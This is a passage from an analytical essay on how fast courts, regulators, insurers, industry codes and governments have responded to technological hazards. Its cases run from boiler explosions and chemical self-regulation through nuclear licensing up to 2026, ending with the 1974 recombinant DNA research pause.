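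The case took about four years, but Borel had first been exposed to asbestos 33 years before he sued. An earlier warning or a limit on asbestos dust might have saved him, but a faster court could not have. The bankruptcy also shows that even a large, profitable company may be unable to pay the damages it owes.

Courts would have other limits even if they were faster. Bennett Moses points out that judges do not ban a technology on their own initiative, so a society that wants a ban needs its legislature. Judges also see one case at a time, which makes it hard to balance several dangers at once. A design change that prevents one kind of accident may cause another, and the people it would hurt are not in court. Cross-examination can expose a bad scientist, but it rarely helps a judge choose between good scientists who disagree. Bennett Moses thinks judges usually understand the technology well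 enough and have more trouble with the legal questions.

### Why did the United States turn to regulators?

In the nineteenth century, Americans relied mainly on courts to deal with the dangers of railways and factories, with poor results. By 1900 industrial accidents were killing about 35,000 people a year. When a worker died, the family received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% of families received nothing. Families had to prove that the company was negligent, and they lost if the worker or a colleague had also been careless. After a railway started a fire in New York, a court ruled in 1866 that the company was liable only for the adjacent house, not for the others that burned.

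In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) attribute the turn to regulators between 1887 and 1917 to the growth of big firms, which had more to gain from the delay and bribery that can defeat a court. They first found the turn puzzling because larger firms can afford to pay larger damages, which on Shavell's second factor should have made lawsuits work better.

The model compares the smallest penalty that would make a firm take care under each system. Let $K$ be the cost of a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident from $P_1$ to $P_2$. If the firm pays for every accident, the payment must be at least $K/(P_1-P_2)$. If it pays only for accidents that happen when it was careless, $K/P_1$ is enough, because a careful firm pays nothing. If an inspector catches careless firms with probability $q$, the fine must be at least $K/q$.

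Suppose a precaution costs a firm $1,000 and lowers the risk of an accident from 10% to 2%, and an inspector catches half of all careless firms. The smallest penalty that makes the precaution worthwhile is $12,500 if the firm is liable for every accident, $10,000 if it is liable only when it was careless, and $2,000 if the inspector fines it for carelessness. If the firm can escape any penalty by spending $30,000 on lawyers or bribes, all three systems work, because paying the penalty is cheaper than escaping it. If the firm is ten times larger and the precaution costs ten times as much, the penalties must rise to $125,000, $100,000 and $20,000. If escape still costs $30,000, the firm will fight the victims in court but obey the inspector, because only the inspector's fine is cheaper to pay than to escape.

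Inspection works better here because inspectors find carelessness more often than accidents reveal it. This is plausible for a missing guard on a machine, but less so for a frontier technology, where inspectors may not yet know how to recognize carelessness. If $q$ fell to 5% in the example, the larger firm's fine would have to be $200,000, and regulation would fail too.

The historical evidence is also less clear-cut than the model. Much of what Glaeser and Shleifer report about corrupt courts comes from reform-minded journalists and politicians, such as Woodrow Wilson, who had reason to stress the worst cases. The low payments to workers' families are firmer evidence that the courts were failing. Legal doctrines that favoured employers could explain them as well as bribery could, but Glaeser and Shleifer argue that the cause doesn't matter, since the firms escaped paying either way.

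Replacing the courts with a regulator was also slow. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railways, but the Cato Institute (2015) notes that the commission could not even suspend a rate while investigating it. Federal judges repeatedly stopped it from widening its powers, and Congress did not let it set rates until 1906, 19 years after creating it. Judges also blocked other regulation. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a state limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract.

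## How quickly do markets and private rule-makers respond?

Private governance doesn't require a statute or a lawsuit. Customers can leave a firm the day after an accident, and an insurer can refuse to renew the firm's policy at the end of the year. Rules for a whole industry usually take much longer. American engineers published a national code for steam boilers 49 years after an insurer began inspecting them, and states then had to write the code into law before it bound everyone.

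### What sets the speed of private control?

Reputation puts pressure on a firm once buyers learn of a problem, trace it to that firm and can buy elsewhere. A restaurant that poisons its customers may lose them within a week, but if a product takes 20 years to cause disease, buyers have nothing to react to in the meantime. Buyers may also be unable to tell firms apart. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls in which most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies were blamed along with careless ones.

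An insurer has to charge at least as much as it expects to pay out. It can charge careful customers less, require precautions or refuse cover. If policies run for a year, a new condition can reach every customer within a year. Setting the right price takes longer, because a new technology has few past claims to estimate the risk from. Refusing cover has little effect on a firm that is willing to go without it.

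Technical standards are slow to write because makers, users and others have to agree on the details. They can then spread quickly if products have to work together or large buyers insist on them.

A firm that others depend on can set rules through its contracts without going through a committee, as browser makers do with the companies that issue web certificates. A large manufacturer can give its suppliers six months to pass a safety audit or lose its orders. How fast they comply depends on when their contracts come up for renewal and how much they need the business. The dominant firm tends to choose terms that suit itself, and people outside the contract have no say.

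Professional norms work fastest when someone controls access to something the profession's members want. Leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, according to the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Scientists who hope to publish therefore have to follow the standards from the start of an experiment, but a company that keeps its results secret can ignore them.

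### How private inspection dealt with exploding boilers

Eighteenth-century steam boilers rarely ran at more than 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. In the nineteenth century engineers began using pressures above 30, and many of the people who tended the boilers did not understand them. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 2 in the first decade of the century to 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, when they killed 710 people, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Better records explain part of the rise, but from about 1840 deaths also grew faster than the use of steam power.

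British manufacturers organised boiler inspections long before Parliament acted. In 1855 a group of 271 steam users around Manchester formed an association whose inspectors checked members' boilers for 30 shillings (£1.50) each a year. Its founder, William Fairbairn, also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Only a fraction of Manchester's boiler users joined, partly because the association paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Companies that combined inspection with insurance appeared from 1859, and by 1864 they had taken so much business that the association had to accept liability too.

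But insurance did not always lead to inspection. Bartrip found that many users bought a token policy, perhaps for £100, to get a cheap inspection, and that insurers with so little at stake sometimes didn't inspect. Suppose that 1 boiler in 500 explodes each year, and that a £1.50 inspection cuts the risk to 1 in 2,000. On a £5,000 policy, the inspection reduces the insurer's expected payout from £10 to £2.50, which more than covers its cost. On a £100 policy, it reduces the expected payout from £0.20 to £0.05, so the insurer saves money by not inspecting.

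The private inspectors also helped keep the state out of inspection. When members of Parliament proposed compulsory inspection in 1869, directors of one insurer lobbied against it, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. Parliament did not pass a Boiler Explosions Act until 1882, and Britain never set up regular state inspection of these boilers.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that steamboat explosions on the western rivers of the United States, per mile travelled by passengers and crew, fell by about 90% between 1825 and 1852. It attributes the fall mainly to gradual improvements in equipment and management. A federal law of 1838 required inspections but did not define them, and it had no measurable effect. A stricter law of 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure.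 In 1853 the explosion rate was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted. By 1860 it was a little under 60% of the prediction, so the law may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

That law did not cover factory boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold factory owners insurance together with inspection. Its "Hartford Standards" soon became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers, according to Munich Re's company history, *If it were just insurance, it wouldn't be HSB*. By 1920 its inspectors had examined the inside of boilers 3.8 million times, found more than 600,000 dangerous defects (about 16 for every 100 inspections) and condemned about 30,000 boilers, according to Cook, in *A Century as a Jurisdiction*. These inspections probably prevented many explosions.

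But it could inspect only the boilers of people who bought its policies. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880. In the early 1900s there were 300 to 400 violent explosions a year, and boiler accidents killed 400 to 500 people. Industry was using far more boilers by then, so each one may have become safer, but private inspection had not solved the problem after 40 years.

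After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in March 1905, the state created a five-man board to write boiler rules, which it published in 1908. Ohio and other states followed with their own codes, so manufacturers had to satisfy a different code in each state, which was difficult and expensive.

The engineers' code was partly a response to this mess. ASME appointed a committee in 1911, and ASME volunteers from manufacturers, users and government agencies helped to write the code, which came out in 1915. It became law in California in January 1917, and by 1921 at least seven states required it for new boilers. Western manufacturers had feared that the code would let eastern rivals take their market, but California's largest maker built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, at 30% lower cost.

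Old boilers were harder to deal with, because many had hidden seams where inspectors could not see cracks. California let their owners keep using them but lowered the permitted pressure as they aged. A boiler that would burst at 495 pounds per square inch could run at 110 in its first ten years and at 90 after twenty.

California also accepted insurers' inspections in place of its own, provided the inspectors held a state certificate. The state thus made safety compulsory while private firms did much of the work. But the arrangement was less flexible than a private code, because California's orders incorporated the 1914 edition and the state did not revise them until 1925.

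### Is soft law faster?

Many scholars think that guidelines, codes and other soft law suit new technologies better than binding rules. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) argues that Congress has too little time and expertise, and that each new technology draws lawmakers' attention away from the last one before they have dealt with it. Once they make a rule, they seldom return to it. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% had been updated once.

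Soft law is easier to try out and abandon. Thierer expects ordinary law to continue to apply, so a firm that follows a voluntary code can still face a product recall or a lawsuit. He accepts formal restrictions in advance for some dangers, particularly catastrophic or irreversible ones.

Gary Marchant, the legal scholar who wrote the Carnegie Council essay, adds that governments often start soft law themselves. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI worldwide, and governments had created more of them than any other kind of organisation. More than a dozen governments had issued guidelines for self-driving cars, for example. Companies have a reason to follow such guidelines if they fear that binding rules will come next. Soft law can also become more binding over time, because a court may hold a firm liable for ignoring a well-established code, and an insurer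 may refuse to cover a firm that does so.

Much of this evidence shows that hard law is slow, not that soft law is fast. Marchant notes that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology 15 years after he took part in debates about regulating it. But general laws may deal with many of its dangers, just as an old regulation may need no update. The boiler code took about four years to write, longer than the 2.4-year average that Public Citizen found for large federal rules. A short list of principles is surely quicker to write than either, but it may not change what anyone does. About two-thirds of Marchant's 634 programmes had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised.

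### Do quick private rules bind?

The best-studied test of private rule-making is Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry. The industry's main trade association created it in October 1989, almost five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but set no specific targets. Each company assessed its own progress, and a board member said the association relied on persuasion without the threat of force. By 2000 it had not expelled anyone for falling short.

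King and Lenox compared members with non-members using reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

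Companies that joined were dirtier than this comparison predicted. Afterwards they improved no faster than the others, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could easily have cited its members' lower emissions as proof that the programme worked. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme had probably not caused the improvement.

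The study is weakened because companies chose whether to join, and few changed their minds later. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to address this by looking at pressures on a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but should not by itself make its Louisiana plant cleaner. They still found no average reduction in pollution, and in some tests members' plants did worse.

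Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a drop of 69%. A different method gave an estimate of 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A likely reason for the better result on accidents is that they can wreck the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

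The association later made members hire outside certifiers, a requirement that took effect in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that this had no clear effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear effect on accidents either. This may be because a company can follow all the required procedures and still pollute as much as before.

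Real penalties may work better. King and Lenox point to the nuclear operators' institute, which could report a failing plant to a federal regulator with the power to shut it down. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the comparison cannot show how much the threat of a shutdown would have achieved in chemicals.

The programme may still have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to its rivals after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Companies could therefore benefit from the programme even if it did nothing to protect people from their emissions.

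### When do markets fail to respond?

When firms share a reputation, each has a reason to let the others pay for safety. Suppose an industry has 50 equal firms, and each can spend $1 million on safety. Each firm that does so creates $5 million in reputational benefits, shared equally across the industry, so it gets back only $100,000. If all 50 spend the money, each gains $5 million for its $1 million, but any one of them would come out $900,000 ahead by dropping out. A penalty of more than $900,000 would make dropping out unprofitable, but antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

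A firm with more than a fifth of the industry would gain more than $1 million from its own spending and might go ahead alone. King and Lenox think this helps to explain why large firms such as DuPont supported Responsible Care. But according to Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, associations have written them only in industries that the public already distrusted or thought unsafe. Such private rules may therefore arrive only after an industry's reputation has been damaged.

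Markets also respond weakly when the victims are not customers. One British boiler explosion brought down a factory beside a school and killed eight children in the playground. The children had no contract with the factory or its insurer, and for much of the century people considered insurance against harm to the public contrary to public policy. The insurer therefore had little financial reason to care where the owner put the boiler. Lawsuits did little to make up for this weakness on American steamboats. Few victims sued, partly because many boat owners had too little money to be worth suing.

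Some harms are too large for an insurer to cover. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so a $1 million precaution that removed the danger would be well worth its cost. But an insurer that could not survive a $100 billion claim might limit its cover to $1 billion, which would reduce its expected payout to $100,000 a year. It would have no reason to pay for the precaution or insist on it, and neither would a firm with few assets to lose.

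## Did state control of nuclear technology come quickly?

State control came quickly inside the United States. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Act put nearly everything needed to make a bomb into public ownership. Agreement between states took far longer. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, when six states already had them. Insurers and courts also helped control civilian nuclear power, and sometimes had more effect on it than the regulator did.

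### How Congress acted within a year

Recognition time was close to zero, because the government had built the bomb itself. Congress held hearings on a first bill on 9 October 1945, nine weeks after Hiroshima. The hearings lasted one day, and the scientists who testified were close to the military, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Other scientists from the bomb laboratories objected that the bill gave a new commission broad, undefined powers and no way to enforce its stated aims. They feared that the army would stay in charge.

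A rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon then gained ground. The Senate approved it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, after what Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls a sometimes bitter debate over military or civilian control. The Act moved authority from the army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The scientists did not get everything they wanted, as last-minute changes added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets, which The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes. Much of the decision time therefore went on settling who within the government should control the bomb. Congress might have had a different law months earlier if it had accepted the first bill.

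The effect time was shorter still. The US Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC the only owner of plants that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The AEC also took ownership of all such material in the country, including any produced later, and had to compensate anyone whose material it took. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became illegal to hold the material without the AEC's permission.

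Congress in 1946 was mostly regulating property the government already owned. The Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme to build the bomb, held plants, materials, records and patents. An order reproduced by PocketLaw transferred the project's property to the AEC. OSHA, by contrast, has to learn what each industry can afford before it can limit a workplace hazard. Few frontier technologies are mostly government-owned when lawmakers begin to regulate them.

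Congress knew it was acting early. It wrote in the first section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that any law on the subject would need revising. It faced the early half of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is still easy to control but its effects are hard to predict.

Congress took eight years to open atomic energy to private companies. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as creating a virtual government monopoly. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially, and electricity companies that wanted to investigate it could not get the technical data. Congress revised the Act in August 1954, mostly because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian reactors. Forecasts at the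 time showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity.

### Why international control took a generation

American law could stop other countries from building a bomb only by keeping American knowledge secret. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) reports that some policymakers expected the monopoly to last indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949. Rosenthal and Stern explain why secrecy failed in a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Soviet spies had obtained secret information during the war, and Soviet scientists were capable of using it. The bombing of Hiroshima had also revealed the greatest secret, that a bomb would work.

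The United States tried early to establish international control of nuclear technology. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, drafted for the American government, proposed a United Nations authority that would own and run all mining, refining and production of fissionable material. The authority would also supply fuel to national power stations and inspect them. Zaidi and Dafoe think people took this radical plan seriously because they expected atomic weapons to destroy cities in the next major war, and because the last war had discredited ordinary politics.

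In 1946 the United States put a version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews scholars' explanations, which include growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. The Soviet Union also saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Only the United States had the bomb at the time, so the two sides would have given up very different things.

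The next attempt required much less of states. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. Less than four years is quite fast for a new international body, but Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that more than a decade had passed since the war. She adds that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military uses. The IAEA inspected particular plants and materials, usually because an exporter had made inspection a condition of supply, but it never owned the world's nuclear fuel.

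States agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and it took effect in 1970, 24 years after the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained by keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. If they are right, better procedures would not have saved much time, because the negotiators had to wait until the main powers wanted the same thing.

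The treaty allows exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment only if the IAEA can inspect their use. That condition does little unless every exporter insists on it, because buyers can otherwise go to the least demanding seller. Exporting countries therefore formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Vermeer dates to 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test. Smugglers and less scrupulous governments have still evaded its rules.

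| Period | International controls | States that acquired nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1957 | The Baruch Plan fails; the IAEA opens at the end of the period | United States, Soviet Union, Britain |
| 1957–1970 | IAEA inspection of particular plants and materials | France, China, Israel (never officially confirmed) |
| Since 1970 | The NPT, and suppliers' export rules from 1974 | India, South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea |

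Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than people feared. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Dozens of countries could build a weapon, but only ten have ever made or acquired their own. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, and three states that inherited Soviet weapons gave them up too. Libya abandoned a secret programme in 2004.

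The treaty deserves only part of the credit for states' restraint. Rosenthal and Stern list many other reasons, including sanctions and American promises to defend allies such as Japan, and they think the explanation may differ from state to state. Eisenhower's programme of sharing civilian technology probably sped up the spread of weapons, as Vermeer notes, although it also produced many parts of the present control system. Control came late and probably slowed the spread, but none of the six states that had weapons before the treaty took effect has given them up.

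### How the AEC wrote its first safety rules

The 1954 Act let private companies build reactors. It also required the AEC to keep making weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. The AEC's staff drafted safety rules quickly, partly because they could borrow some from a professional body.

Soon after X-rays were discovered in the 1890s, scientists learned that radiation could cause burns, sterility and cancer. In 1934 an American committee of professional societies and equipment makers recommended the first numerical limit for people who worked with radiation, 0.1 roentgen a day. The committee had no legal authority, but it could revise its recommendations without a formal procedure. In 1946 it stopped describing any dose as harmless, after experiments showed that even small amounts could damage reproductive cells. By 1948 it had decided to halve the limit, to 0.3 roentgen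 for a six-day week. The Atomic Energy Commission proposed rules based on the committee's work in 1955, and they took effect in 1957. Private experts therefore took about four decades to set a limit, but they did so 23 years before the state made one binding on reactor owners.

The AEC could also decide on individual reactors quickly, because the 1954 Act required a company to get one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. The AEC could let construction start while safety questions remained open, then settle them before the company loaded fuel.

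In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an unusually advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission granted a conditional permit on 2 August, after about seven months. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. One commissioner who voted for the permit said that waiting for proper assurance "might delay a very important program".

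The AEC made this decision quickly because it put off the hardest question. It could still have refused the operating licence, but by then the companies would have spent a great deal of money and had strong reason to fight a refusal. The AEC also badly wanted to show progress. Walker and Wellock find that it took safety seriously but considered industrial growth more urgent.

### What insurers and courts added

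For a short time, private insurers' caution restrained the nuclear industry more effectively than the Atomic Energy Commission did. Insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but a severe accident might cost much more. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would build its plant near New York but would not load fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant it was already building.

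Congress removed that restraint with the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957, three years after opening the industry to private firms. The Act promised $500 million of government cover on top of the private $60 million. Nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident, and Senator Clinton Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily. He wanted a limit so that the industry would not get a "blank check". The Act protected victims, but Walker and Wellock think its purpose was largely to promote the industry.

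The Act also gave electricity companies less reason to worry about a large accident. Private insurers would pay $60 million of the first $560 million in claims, or about 11%. They had never offered more than that, so the Act did not change their reasons for insisting on precautions. But the electricity companies no longer had to risk their other assets on the next $500 million, and that risk had been one of their strongest reasons to hold back.

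Anderson used the same bill to correct what had gone wrong on Lake Erie. The bill made the advisory committee permanent by law, made its reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to get the insurance. The correction came about a year after the disputed permit, which is fast for a revision, and it depended on being attached to a popular bill.

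The courts intervened most clearly in a case about the environment. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. In December the AEC proposed to rely on other agencies' assessments, and to have its licensing boards consider the environment only if somebody raised the subject. It feared that full reviews would delay new plants. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and on 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's approach "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC announced on 26 August that it would not appeal.

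The court rejected the AEC's approach within about eight months of the proposal, and the agency gave way 34 days later. That is much faster than most of the rule-making and litigation described earlier. The judges had a recent statute to apply and a single federal agency to instruct. The AEC also had a new chairman, James Schlesinger, who wanted to repair its reputation. In October he told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political and commercial battles. A quick ruling could still slow licensing, and electricity companies expected long delays for plants that were nearly ready.

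Courts were less helpful on thermal pollution, the warm water that power stations discharge into rivers and lakes, where it can harm fish. The AEC said it could regulate only radiation, and federal courts agreed. Congress later gave it authority over warm water too, but Walker and Wellock think the electricity companies did more to end the dispute. The companies had resisted paying for cooling towers, then found that lawsuits, delays and lost public goodwill hurt them more than the expense. By 1971 most nuclear plants being built or planned on inland waterways included cooling systems. The threat of litigation seems to have worked even though the courts would not make the AEC act.

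In the same years the AEC tried to settle another safety question with a quick rule. Reactors have emergency systems to cool the core if the normal coolant escapes, and some small-scale tests had cast doubt on whether these would work. In June 1971 the AEC published interim requirements before its own expert group had finished studying the problem. Critics called the requirements vague, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared their doubts. The agency then held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the requirements. The interim version gave the public some protection in the meantime, but the haste convinced many people that the AEC cared more about promoting reactors than about safety.

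Private rules in this industry also depended on the state. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, nuclear plant operators set up an institute that relied on the federal regulator's power to shut down a failing plant.

### How long does it take to revise a reactor rule?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, inherited licensing rules from 1956 and added a second set in 1989. Both suited reactors cooled by ordinary water. A company with a different design had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for that design, which was slow and expensive but possible.

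The NRC noticed the mismatch long before it changed its rules. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) traces the effort to a 1986 policy statement on advanced reactors. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC explored reform from the mid-2000s but made no formal change. In 2019, Congress ordered it to finish a new set of rules, suitable for any kind of reactor, by 31 December 2027.

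The result, known as Part 53, lets a company show that its design meets safety goals instead of requiring the specific equipment found in older plants. The NRC published a proposal on 31 October 2024 and took comments until the end of February 2025. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that some developers had called earlier drafts unusable and that the NRC made several changes in response. The NRC (2026) issued the final rule on 25 March 2026, almost two years before the legal deadline, and it took effect on 29 April.

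The final rule came before that deadline, but it did not come fast. The rule-making took more than five years, according to Nuclear News, and the final rule came about 17 months after the proposal. Counting from the 1986 policy statement, revision took 40 years. Few companies may have needed a new rule for much of that time, so not all 40 years should be counted as harmful delay, but the seven years after Congress gave a direct order are harder to excuse.

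President Trump tried to go much faster. In May 2025, in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, he told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. It had to propose new rules by 23 February 2026 and finish them by 23 November 2026, nine and 18 months after the order. Trump also called for a decision on any new reactor within 18 months of the application. He told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, which radiation experts had largely accepted by the 1940s.

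Part 53 was already well advanced by the time of the order. Comments had closed three months earlier, and the order can account for at most the last ten months of the work.

The NRC finished the first major change to its reactor rules under the order on 22 October 2026, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. It had proposed the change less than seven months earlier, on 2 April. That is very quick for a large federal rule, but the change was narrow. It lets companies support an application with test results from government demonstration reactors, but they must still prove that the commercial plant is safe.

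Other parts of the overhaul fell behind. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that appeared around the start of July, about four months after the deadline for proposals. Newsroom America lists another broad proposal in September, and rules for very small reactors that the NRC had published in May were still only a proposal in October. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected final rules to keep appearing well into 2027, past the president's deadline (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The president's order seems to have sped up the rule-making, but it did not produce a wholesale revision in 18 months.

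Two of the rules the NRC did finish change the safeguards Anderson won in 1957. Public hearings on disputed applications, which often took years, should now take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains. The time will be saved mainly by holding hearings during the staff's technical review instead of after it. That seems to speed things up without giving up much, though people may have to argue their case before they have seen the staff's conclusions. The NRC also narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to novel designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The Lake Erie reactor would presumably still qualify for review.

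The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that the president's orders have compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now get White House approval for changes in regulation. Nieh rejects this and says the NRC will take longer than 18 months to review a reactor if safety requires it. Approvals have previously taken several years. The 18-month limit is more than twice as long as the AEC took to issue the Lake Erie permit in 1956, but the limit covers permission to run a reactor as well as to build it.

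## Who acted first on biotechnology: scientists, governments or courts?

Scientists acted first on recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of them called for a pause in the most dangerous experiments, about a year after researchers first put such DNA into bacteria. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 but took until 1986 to settle which agencies would regulate the resulting products. Courts became important once companies wanted to patent organisms and universities wanted to release them outdoors. The order varied on later questions. Britain banned reproductive cloning within three weeks of a court ruling, while the European Union will have taken ten years to change its rules on gene-edited crops.

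### How scientists paused their own research

Recognition time was very short because the people developing the technique were the first to worry about it. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was joining DNA from different sources, including a virus that carried tumour genes. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, feared for laboratory workers if those genes got into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He had not yet published the technique.

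By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where they worked. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy turned to Berg, who met a small group of colleagues in April 1974. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* recounts that the group recommended a temporary pause in the most dangerous experiments and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines. The group also wanted an international meeting to assess the hazards. *Science* published the group's letter on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

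The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days, most participants agreed that research should resume under strict safeguards. An NIH committee turned their recommendations into guidelines, which came out in the summer of 1976.

The guidelines set two kinds of protection for each type of experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At its middle level, scientists had to use a strain of *E. coli* of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

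The NIH produced the guidelines about 16 months after Asilomar and almost two years after the letter, only a little faster than the 2.4 years Public Citizen found for large federal rules. The response was fast because of the temporary measures. The pause covered the first seven months, and the Asilomar recommendations then gave laboratories something to follow until the guidelines were ready.

The NIH was also quick to revise the guidelines, which included a procedure for amending them. It began to relax them at the end of 1978, as experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. It is therefore hard to say how much harm the pause prevented, and it may have prevented none. But the pause did show that scientists could stop one another from doing something before anyone knew whether it was safe.

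### Why did the pause hold?

Very few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and the people who ran the leading ones supported the pause. Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter. They also gave up fairly little, since the pause covered only some experiments and would last only until the meeting.

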